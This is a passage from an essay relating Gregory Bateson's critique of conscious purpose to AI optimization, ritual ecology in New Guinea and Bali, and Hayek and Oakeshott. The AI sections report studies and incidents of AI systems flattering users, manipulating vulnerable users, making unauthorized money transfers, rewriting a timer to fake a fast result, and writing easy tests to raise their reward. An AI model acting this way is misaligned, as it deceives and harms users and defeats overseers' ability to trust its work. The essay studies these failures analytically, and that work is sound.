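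De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, name Bateson among the cyberneticians who thought that nobody can fully know a complex system and that people should engage with it experimentally. They cite this view through the historian Andrew Pickering and do not discuss conscious purpose, but their own example is close to Bateson's concerns. When a prosecutor's office uses a model to rank cases, the ranking affects which witnesses the staff interview and which evidence they analyse, and so it changes which cases look strong the next time. De Unánue and Sobrino object to treating such loops as a technical problem with a stable solution, and they want institutions to keep watching and adjusting.

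Nobody seems to have documented that Bateson's argument about purpose influenced AI safety research. The two may be similar partly because they share intellectual roots, since Bateson and Wiener learned from each other at the Macy conferences. AI safety researchers may also have reached similar ideas independently, because anyone who builds an optimizer soon finds out what its score leaves out.

### Flattery and other results

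Developers of language models ran into this problem early. To train a model to give answers people like, they usually collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices. They then train the language model to get high scores from the reward model, which serves as a proxy for human opinion.

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI measured what happens when a system is optimized too far against an imperfect measure of what people want. Because human judgments are expensive to collect, the researchers used one large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller models to imitate it. When they optimized against a small model, the score it gave kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell. The fall came later when the imitating model was larger or had more training data.

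One of their methods was to generate many answers and keep the one that the small model rated highest. The gain on the large model roughly followed the formula d(α − βd), where d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the original model's. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the gain is 2.5 when d is 5 and zero when d is 10. The gain rises and then falls, as in the budget example. The models are small by current standards, and a reward model is not a person, so the exact curve matters less than its shape.

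OpenAI met a version of the problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, along with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but its scores on standard evaluations and a trial with a small group of users looked good, and OpenAI released it. The company also said it had focused on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with the model change over time.

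The company's explanation fits Bateson's picture closely. A circuit kept one variable steady, somebody added a signal for something desirable, and the circuit weakened without anyone intending it. But this is the company's account of its own mistake, and outsiders could not check which change caused the damage.

Later in 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, those who got flattering advice about a personal conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated the flattering answers higher and were more willing to use the model again. Developers train on user ratings, but none was measuring the harm to users' friendships.

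A feedback loop can also run through a model while it is in use, without any training. In 2024 Alexander Pan, Erik Jones and colleagues had a language model write Twitter posts and revise them based on how earlier ones had done. Over successive rounds the posts became more engaging but also more toxic. In another test, an agent trying to make a payment received an error message about insufficient funds, and some models responded by moving money from another account without permission.

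In both of Pan's tests, the agent used feedback to adjust its actions until it reached the goal, as Adam did when he fetched a second box. That feedback covered engagement and payment but not toxicity or permission.

### Not knowing and not caring

A person can't take into account a consequence he doesn't notice, so Bateson had little need to separate what a planner sees from what he wants. The distinction matters for an artificial optimizer, because its designers can give it a very full model of the world and a score that depends on very few variables. Here, an optimizer "cares" about a variable only in the sense that the variable counts in its score.

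The farmer's field shows why the difference matters. The farmer, who didn't know the equations, sprayed at a rate of 0.3 and ended up with 800 insects and 70 birds. Suppose he hands the work to a program that has both equations exactly right and one instruction, to keep the number of insects as low as possible for as long as possible. The program would calculate that nest boxes can lower the average only to about 400 insects, whereas a spray that kills both species would eliminate the insects at any rate above 1. It would therefore spray above that rate and never stop, which would leave no birds either.

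The same thing happens at the bank. Perdomo and colleagues calculated what a predictor should forecast if it accounts for its own influence and its only goal is to minimise squared error, the usual measure of accuracy. With the figures above, it should predict 83.3% for the risky applicants, and 76.7% of them will then default. That forecast is further from the actual default rate than the 75% forecast, which came true exactly. Its average squared error is nevertheless lower, 0.183 against 0.1875, because it pushes the default rate further from even, which makes people more predictable. The risky applicants default more often than they did when nobody saw the circuit, though the safe ones default a little less.

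A bank would lose money this way and so have its own reason to stop, but a firm paid for the accuracy of the credit scores it sells would not. In *Performative Prediction*, a review with the same main title as the original paper, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish learning how people behave from steering them, which means changing how they behave. They discuss performative power, a measure of how much a platform can steer its participants through its predictions. A lone forecaster has almost none, while a platform that many people depend on may have a great deal.

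A more complete view of a feedback circuit can help whoever controls the score steer it more effectively. In 2024 Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only about 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with the rest. Simulated users are cruder than people, but the result casts doubt on the hope that better perception will bring better behaviour.

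In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported a case that bears more directly on the question of knowledge. METR asked OpenAI's model o3 to make a program run faster, and in one run o3 rewrote the timer so that it would always show a fast result. When METR asked it ten times whether the user had intended this, it answered no every time. These later answers don't prove that o3 represented the user's intention while it was working, but the information was evidently available to it, so a lack of knowledge is not the most likely explanation.

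Bateson's second premise is doubtful for artificial optimizers. His fifth, that acting on arcs disturbs the circuits, can still hold for an optimizer that sees whole circuits but values only one variable in them. Mao's officials and the users of fossil fuel had already shown that people can know about a return path and carry on anyway. They lacked the part of Bateson's wisdom that means being guided by what one knows.

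### Scoring the long run

If the trouble lies in the score, one response is to score later consequences, so that the effects of an action have time to return through the circuit and be counted. Reinforcement learning allows for this, because the system learns from rewards that may arrive long after the actions that caused them. Perdomo and colleagues noted that any problem of performative prediction can be recast as reinforcement learning.

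In 2025 Kaiqu Liang and colleagues at Princeton tested this with simulated shopping assistants. When evaluators rated the assistant right after the conversation, before seeing how the purchase turned out, training made it better at pleasing them but worse at getting them what they needed. For example, it would imply that a product had a feature it lacked. When evaluators saw the outcome before rating, the assistant learned to be more truthful, and people did better with it.

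However, looking further ahead doesn't fix a faulty score. Also in 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a model that wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded if the program passed. When they trained it on that final reward, it learned to write easy tests because doing so raised its later score. When they instead trained it one step at a time, with an overseer judging whether each step looked sensible, it didn't learn to do this. The second method was safer because the overseer, rather than the model, considered the later consequences of each step.

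Waiting for real outcomes also slows training. A developer who waits a year to see how each round of advice worked out can complete only ten rounds of training in ten years, and by then the users and their problems will have changed. Liang's group avoided the wait by simulating the outcomes, but somebody has to decide which consequences the simulation includes.

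## What could correct the partial view?

A designer who scores later consequences still has to choose which ones to score. Bateson looked for ways to notice things that nobody had thought to choose. He expected to find them in activities where purpose has less influence on what reaches consciousness. In paragraph 19 of the 1968 conference paper, he listed love, the arts, contact with animals and nature, and religion. In the London lecture, he also proposed humility. He gave few reasons in either place, but his other papers suggest why each should help.

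### The correctives

Bateson thought love was the most important corrective. He borrowed the philosopher Martin Buber's distinction between "I-It" relations, the normal way of dealing with objects, and "I-Thou" relations. People also have I-It relations with each other wherever purpose matters more than love. On Bateson's theory, love should change what people notice. A man who only wants a lift from his neighbour notices whether her car is outside, but if he is fond of her, he also notices that she has started to limp.

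Bateson thought a person might have an I-Thou relation with a society or an ecosystem, if these are enough like living things. But love is selective too, and a father who adores his son may be slow to see that the boy is a bully.

The argument for the arts depends on what psychoanalysts call "primary process", the kind of thinking found in dreams. It has no tenses and no simple "not", and it doesn't label its metaphors as metaphors. Bateson thought conscious language mostly picks out things and describes them, whereas primary process is mostly about relationships. For example, someone troubled that his friends are leaving him behind may dream of missing a train. Since circuits consist of relationships, the arts, which draw on this kind of thinking, might make people more aware of circuits.

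However, Bateson meant relationships such as love, fear and dependence between a person and other people or the surroundings. Someone can be very sensitive to these and still not know what spiders do for a rice field.

Bateson said only that contact with nature perhaps sometimes breeds wisdom. Lowney (2021), in *Beautiful Minds*, explains one way this could happen. Bateson thought that beauty can carry information about the health of an animal or a habitat, so a person might sense that something is wrong with a wood before knowing what it is. Beauty is an unreliable guide, though. Water hyacinth has lovely flowers but chokes lakes, and few people would have guessed from vultures' looks that they were the birds India most needed to keep.

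Bateson said almost nothing about religion in the 1968 paper, but he ended with the Book of Job. Job is pious, sensible and successful, and when he loses everything he demands an explanation. The Voice out of the Whirlwind asks him whether he knows when the wild goats give birth, reminding him how much goes on that has nothing to do with him. Religion can also make people surer of their purposes, and in London Bateson recommended only "the best of religion".

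Bateson proposed humility "simply as an item of a scientific philosophy", because he expected many people to dislike it as a moral principle. He reasoned that people are parts of larger systems, and that a part can never control the whole. A part can't control every detail of the whole, but it can control one variable very well, as a governor does with an engine's speed. His argument does imply that anyone who succeeds in controlling one variable should expect changes elsewhere, as with Prohibition.

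### A painting from Batuan

Bateson gave one extended example of how art could correct the partial view. In 1937 Ida Bagus Djati Sura, of Batuan, Bali, painted the start of a cremation procession. Bateson analysed the picture in his 1967 paper on art, asking what correction "in the direction of wisdom" a person would gain from making or viewing it.

He began with the leaves in the background. A Batuan painter draws each leaf in pencil, outlines it in ink, and fills it with smaller and smaller washes that darken towards the middle. A good picture has five or six washes on each leaf, and this one has three or four. The repetition shows that the painter has control, so the viewer can take any variation as deliberate. In the same way, only a violinist who can hold a steady tone can vary it for musical effect.

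The lower half of the picture shows a turbulent crowd of men. Above them, women with offerings on their heads look so calm that the musicians beside them seem to be sitting, though they are supposed to be walking. Western viewers would expect the calm part to be at the bottom. The cremation tower fills almost a third of the picture but hardly stands out, and neither does the coffin. Bateson also saw a sexual pun and a possible image of Balinese society, in which smooth manners cover passion. He thought that treating the picture as being about only one of these subjects would make it trivial, because it was about the relationship they had in common.

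Bateson took the picture to mean that choosing either turbulence or serenity as a human purpose would be a "vulgar error", since each depends on the other. He thought the experience of painting it must have exposed this error to the painter.

Bateson meant that the painting could correct a person, at most, by making them less inclined to pick one good thing and pursue it without limit, not by teaching them about a particular circuit. This is close to the 1967 definition of wisdom as a sense of the fact of circuitry. But the evidence is Bateson's own reading of one picture. He did not report asking the painter or any Balinese viewer what they learned from it, and another critic could interpret it quite differently.

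Bali is also an awkward place to look for the effects of art, since so many of its people paint, carve, dance or play music. Starting in December 1965, soldiers and civilian gangs there killed people they accused of being communists. The historian Geoffrey Robinson estimated that about 80,000 died, roughly 5% of the population. The killings show that people in a society with a great deal of art can still treat their neighbours as enemies to be removed. They don't show that art has no effect, because nobody knows how the Balinese would have behaved without it.

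### Both parts of the mind

In his 1970 Korzybski lecture, Bateson called the attempt to separate intellect from emotion monstrous, because he thought emotions are also a kind of reasoning, concerned with relationships. He said he was not advocating more emotion or less intellect, and he compared psychologists who preached against the intellect to physicists who would throw away mathematics.

Bateson had mixed views on LSD. In 1970 he described losing the division between himself and the music he was listening to, and called this state "surely more correct" than the ordinary feeling that "I hear the music". In the London lecture, though, he had doubted that such drugs bring wisdom. He suspected that people needed a synthesis of the conscious and unconscious views, which he said was "more difficult".

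Bateson never gave a method for the synthesis, but he modeled it on artistic skill. Years of practice turn a painter's brushwork into habit, which leaves his conscious mind free to decide how one patch of leaves should differ from another. On this view, people become wiser by training the conscious and unconscious parts of the mind to work together, and a drug that only loosens one of them is a poor substitute.

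### Pigs for the ancestors

Bateson's other correctives are hard to test, but anthropologists have studied whether ritual can protect people from the effects of a partial view. The best-known case is Roy Rappaport's study of the Tsembaga, a group of about 200 people in the New Guinea highlands. Bateson influenced Rappaport's work on self-regulating systems and the sacred, according to AnthroBase's *Rappaport, Roy Abraham ("Skip") (1926-1997)*. In *Ritual Regulation of Environmental Relations among a New Guinea People* (1967), Rappaport argued that the group's rituals form a circuit that keeps pigs, gardens and people in balance. He gave the full account in his book *Pigs for the Ancestors*.

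The cycle begins when a war ends. The Tsembaga plant a sacred shrub and kill most of their pigs to thank their ancestors for help in the fighting. They still owe the ancestors more pigs, and until they have given them they may not uproot the shrub or go to war. The herd grows for years. Pigs eat garden crops, so the women, who do most of the work of feeding them, have to grow more food. Pigs also break into gardens, and their owners quarrel. When enough people are fed up with this, the men agree that there are enough pigs for the ancestors. They uproot the shrub, hold a festival that lasts about a year, and kill most of the herd, giving much of the pork to their allies, after which they are free to fight again.

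The circuit satisfies Bateson's rule that a control should respond to a harmless signal. Suppose 50 women will put up with three pigs each, while the land could feed six per woman. Their complaints then stop the herd at 150, long before it reaches the 300 that would ruin the gardens, and nobody has to know how many pigs the land can feed.

Correcting the partial view doesn't require true beliefs about ecology either. Rappaport distinguished people's own picture of their world, which for the Tsembaga included ancestors and spirits, from an ecologist's picture of it. He held that people's own picture should be judged by whether it leads them to act suitably. Similarly, Bateson wrote that a shark's genes contain no hydrodynamics, only instructions for a body of the shape that hydrodynamics requires.

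Rappaport had limited evidence for his theory. A Japanese summary of the study, *事例9 Rappaport/Madang州/ツェンバガ*, dates his fieldwork from October 1962 to December 1963. He therefore saw the end of one cycle and had to reconstruct the rest, so he couldn't show that the cycle keeps returning to the same balance. The summary also reports that steel tools had replaced stone ones by the early 1950s and that dysentery and measles, which arrived with Europeans, had killed many people. A group recovering from epidemics may have had plenty of land for reasons unrelated to ritual.

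Other critics asked why anyone would follow the rules for the good of the group. James Peoples pointed out in 1982 that a household gains from keeping extra pigs while its neighbours bear part of the burden, so an explanation has to include what each household gains from stopping.

Several researchers built simulations to test Rappaport's theory. According to *Culture and human agro-ecosystem dynamics*, they could make models that supported it, but these models were extremely sensitive to the numbers chosen. A control that works only for a narrow range of birth rates or pig appetites would be fragile in practice, so the simulations show little more than that the mechanism is possible.

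### Water temples

Bali's rice terraces provide better evidence because the government interfered with the ritual. Bali has about 1,200 water collectives, or *subaks*, according to Plexus Institute's *Water Temples Sustain Intricate Systems*. Their members meet at temples along the streams for ceremonies that also determine who plants when.

The timing matters because neighbours who plant together all need water at once, but if they plant at different times, pests move from harvested fields to growing ones. When a large area lies fallow and flooded at the same time, the pests have nowhere to go.

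Stephen Lansing, the American anthropologist who studied the temples, and the economist John Miller modeled this as a game in 2005. Two farmers share a stream, and a full harvest counts as 1. If they plant together, the upstream farmer gets 1, but the downstream farmer loses part of the harvest to water shortage. If they plant at different times, both lose part of their harvest to pests. The numbers below are illustrative.

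| Loss to shortage | Loss to pests | Plant together (upstream, downstream) | Plant apart (upstream, downstream) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.5 |

In the first row, both farmers prefer to plant together. In the second, the downstream farmer would do better by planting apart, but the upstream farmer would then lose half his harvest. The upstream farmer controls the water, so he has a selfish reason to share it. If he gives up water worth 0.2 of a harvest and they plant together, he gets 0.8 and the downstream farmer gets 0.6, which is better for both than planting apart.

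From the early 1970s, the Indonesian government urged farmers to plant new high-yielding rice as often as they could, regardless of the temple schedule. Within a few years, farmers had trouble sharing water and pests multiplied. The Santa Fe Institute, where Lansing is an external professor, says that Balinese yields were falling in the 1980s. Lansing warned development officials that the rituals were a working system of management, but the officials went ahead with their plan, according to the National Science Foundation's *SBE Nuggets*.

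Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer then simulated the rivers using historical rainfall and found that the temple schedules did far better than the government's policy. In another run, 172 subaks began with random planting schedules, and each year every subak copied its most successful neighbour. Within about ten simulated years, without anyone planning it, groups of neighbours were planting on the same schedule, harvests had risen, and the groups looked much like the real temple networks. The National Science Foundation reports that officials finally acknowledged the serious harm they had done.

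The result depends on assumptions about how pests spread and how farmers choose whom to copy. Stefan Helmreich, another anthropologist, objected in 1999 that the model leaves out kings, colonial taxes and the modern state, all of which affected how the Balinese shared water. Lansing told Rethink, an online magazine, that flooding the fields had eliminated pest outbreaks for centuries, but nobody kept records that could confirm this.

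The temples support Bateson less than they first appear to. Farmers and priests knew they were managing water and pests, so they were acting with conscious purpose, which they pursued in meetings where each farmer had to listen to people with a different problem. The ceremonies brought the right people together and gave the agreement authority. Farmers went back to the temple schedules but kept planting the new kinds of rice, so not everything new was harmful.

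### When to trust what people inherit

Other rituals have been disastrous. Among the Fore, who also live in the New Guinea highlands, families used to eat their dead relatives as part of the funeral. This spread kuru, a fatal brain disease, which killed more than 2,500 people after doctors began counting in 1957. The Fore blamed sorcerers for the disease. They stopped eating their dead around 1960, and kuru slowly disappeared.

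The Fore had little chance of discovering the circuit, because people could fall ill decades after the funeral. Balinese farmers see the results of a bad schedule within a season. People can build knowledge into a custom without understanding it, but only if the results come back soon enough to change the custom.

So people need some way to decide which inherited arrangements deserve respect. Bostrom and Sandberg (2009), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, offered a test for proposals to improve the human body. They asked why, if the change would be an improvement, people have not already evolved it. Someone who can't answer has reason to suspect that the change will backfire. *Evolution heuristic*, an online encyclopedia entry on the idea, calls this a presumption against the proposal. Bostrom and Sandberg accepted three kinds of answer.

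- The tradeoffs have changed. A body that stores fat easily was useful when food was often short, and it is harmful beside a full refrigerator.
- Evolution had different aims. It favours having many descendants, whereas a couple may want two children and use contraception.
- Evolution could not have produced the change. No human body can grow a steel pin for a broken hip.

The test was made for bodies, but it also works quite well on the rice terraces. The new seeds pass because the Balinese couldn't have bred them, which explains why they weren't already planting them. Continuous planting fails because farmers could have tried it at any time, and the officials had no good explanation for why they weren't already doing it. Asking in 1970 why farmers didn't plant continuously might have saved several harvests.

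It works less well for the Tsembaga. Their ritual cycle may protect the land, but it also includes wars, and the ritual was not selected by the criteria that people who want to survive those wars would use. Selection is also weaker among customs than among genes, because a custom may last only because it suits powerful men. The presumption in favour of a custom should therefore be weaker, and weaker still if its harms appear late, as they did with kuru.

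### Trying to be less purposive

A person who takes up painting in order to become wise has a purpose, so Bateson's remedy seems to rely on the conscious purpose it is meant to correct. He noticed this difficulty early. In 1942 Margaret Mead recommended that social scientists stop working towards a fixed plan for society and choose only a direction. Bateson commented that a layman might hear this as advice to discard purpose in order to achieve a purpose, and that it resembled sayings in Christianity and Taoism.

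Bateson defended Mead by pointing to what people learn while pursuing a goal. A planner who trains children to spy on their parents may get the information he wants, but the children also learn an attitude to authority that they will keep for life. Mead's advice was to judge each act by the values already present in it, which still allows people to have aims.

Bateson gave a second reply in the London lecture. He said that an artist may consciously intend to make a picture and even to sell it, but while making it he has to relax his control and let the rest of his mind take part. Similarly, a person can go to bed on purpose but can't fall asleep by trying hard. The reply is sound and has a little experimental support. The people who learned most about Vollmeyer's tank had no target, although they had some purpose in agreeing to take part.

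Lowney discusses Bateson's example of the alcoholic, who reaffirms his dependence on the bottle by fighting it, and relapses. Alcoholics Anonymous tells him to surrender and to recognise a power greater than himself. In 2020 John Kelly and colleagues reviewed trials of treatments that encourage people to join Alcoholics Anonymous and found that about 42% were abstinent after a year, compared with 35% in other treatments. But this is not good evidence that surrender is what helps, because Kelly's other research suggests that much of the benefit comes from having new friends who don't drink.

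### Whom to trust with a decision

In the 1970 lecture, Bateson said that the most important task was perhaps to learn to think in the new way, but added, "I don't know how to think that way." He could explain that a man, an axe and a tree form one circuit, but when he cut down a tree he still thought that Gregory Bateson was cutting it down. He suggested that "we should trust no policy decisions" from people who do not yet have the habit of thinking in the new way.

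By that rule, nobody should have trusted Bateson, who two months later urged the Hawaii senators to pass a bill. The rule also gives no way to tell who has the habit. A politician could claim to have it, and people who believed him would stop checking his decisions, which is the opposite of what Bateson wanted.

It makes better sense as advice to be suspicious of everyone, including oneself. The useful question is then how a decision-maker will find out that he was wrong. William Foege needed to hear about new cases to control smallpox in Nigeria, but he didn't need an unusual sense of self.

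### Does it mean doing nothing?

Bateson's doubts about activists came partly from experience. According to Guddemi, taking part in deception during the Second World War disillusioned Bateson, though he thought the war justified. In the 1950s, he saw people defend lobotomy as in the patient's interest. He came to prefer conversation and careful inquiry to urgent action, even action against things he opposed.

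Guddemi describes the result as "a kind of Taoist double bind". In a double bind, as Bateson used the term in his work on families, a person receives contradictory demands at different levels and cannot satisfy both. Here people learn that they are destroying the systems they live in, which seems to call for action, but also that their wish to fix things quickly is part of what destroys those systems.

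But doing nothing also changes variables. When Sri Lanka stopped spraying against malaria, the disease came back. A government that stops burning coal and one that carries on are both intervening in the climate, and continuing last year's policy doesn't make the second intervention more modest. Lowney makes a similar point about politics, where he finds danger in both radical change and rigid attempts to keep everything as it is.

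Bateson's argument suggests that a planner who has probably missed something should favour steps that he can reverse, take them in one place first, and watch more than the thing he is trying to change. These rules would have counted strongly against releasing the wolfsnail in Hawaii but would have allowed a trial of new rice. However, people who need help may have to wait for the results of the trial.

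Guddemi also quotes Rappaport's view that "knowledge can never replace respect" in dealings with ecosystems. Respect is a good reason to go slowly, but chemists had to test dead birds to discover that a painkiller was killing the vultures.

### Hayek and Oakeshott

Two conservative critics of planning reached similar conclusions without cybernetics, though one of them, the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek, refused the label "conservative". In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek argued that no planner can have the knowledge that a whole economy uses, because it is scattered among millions of people. In his example, a source of tin disappears, the price rises, and people all over the world use less tin without knowing why. This is negative feedback, and it requires very little awareness from anyone.

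But Hayek blamed central planning. He was content for individuals to pursue their own purposes because he thought prices would coordinate them. Bateson distrusted companies that exist to enlarge themselves, and the loss of the vultures shows why prices are not enough. Diclofenac was cheap because nobody selling or buying it had to pay for that loss.

The English philosopher Michael Oakeshott was closer to Bateson. In *Rationalism in Politics* (1947), he distinguished technical knowledge, which people can write down as rules, from practical knowledge, which they acquire only by practicing alongside people who already have it. A cookbook summarizes what someone who can cook knows, but it can't teach a person who has never been in a kitchen to cook. Bateson's carpenter, who worked without thinking about each step, had practical knowledge. Oakeshott also valued poetry because a person enjoying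 it is not trying to get anything.

Oakeshott looked for wisdom in a society's political traditions, while Bateson thought Western traditions were the source of the trouble and turned to Bali, Zen and the Book of Job. Hayek wanted a remedy through law and competition that would work whatever people were like. Bateson's remedy depended on individuals changing how they see themselves, which is slower and harder to check.

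Oakeshott said of Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* that a plan to resist all planning may be better than its opposite, but it belongs to the same style of politics. The same criticism could apply to Bateson, who asked a state government to help change the way people think.
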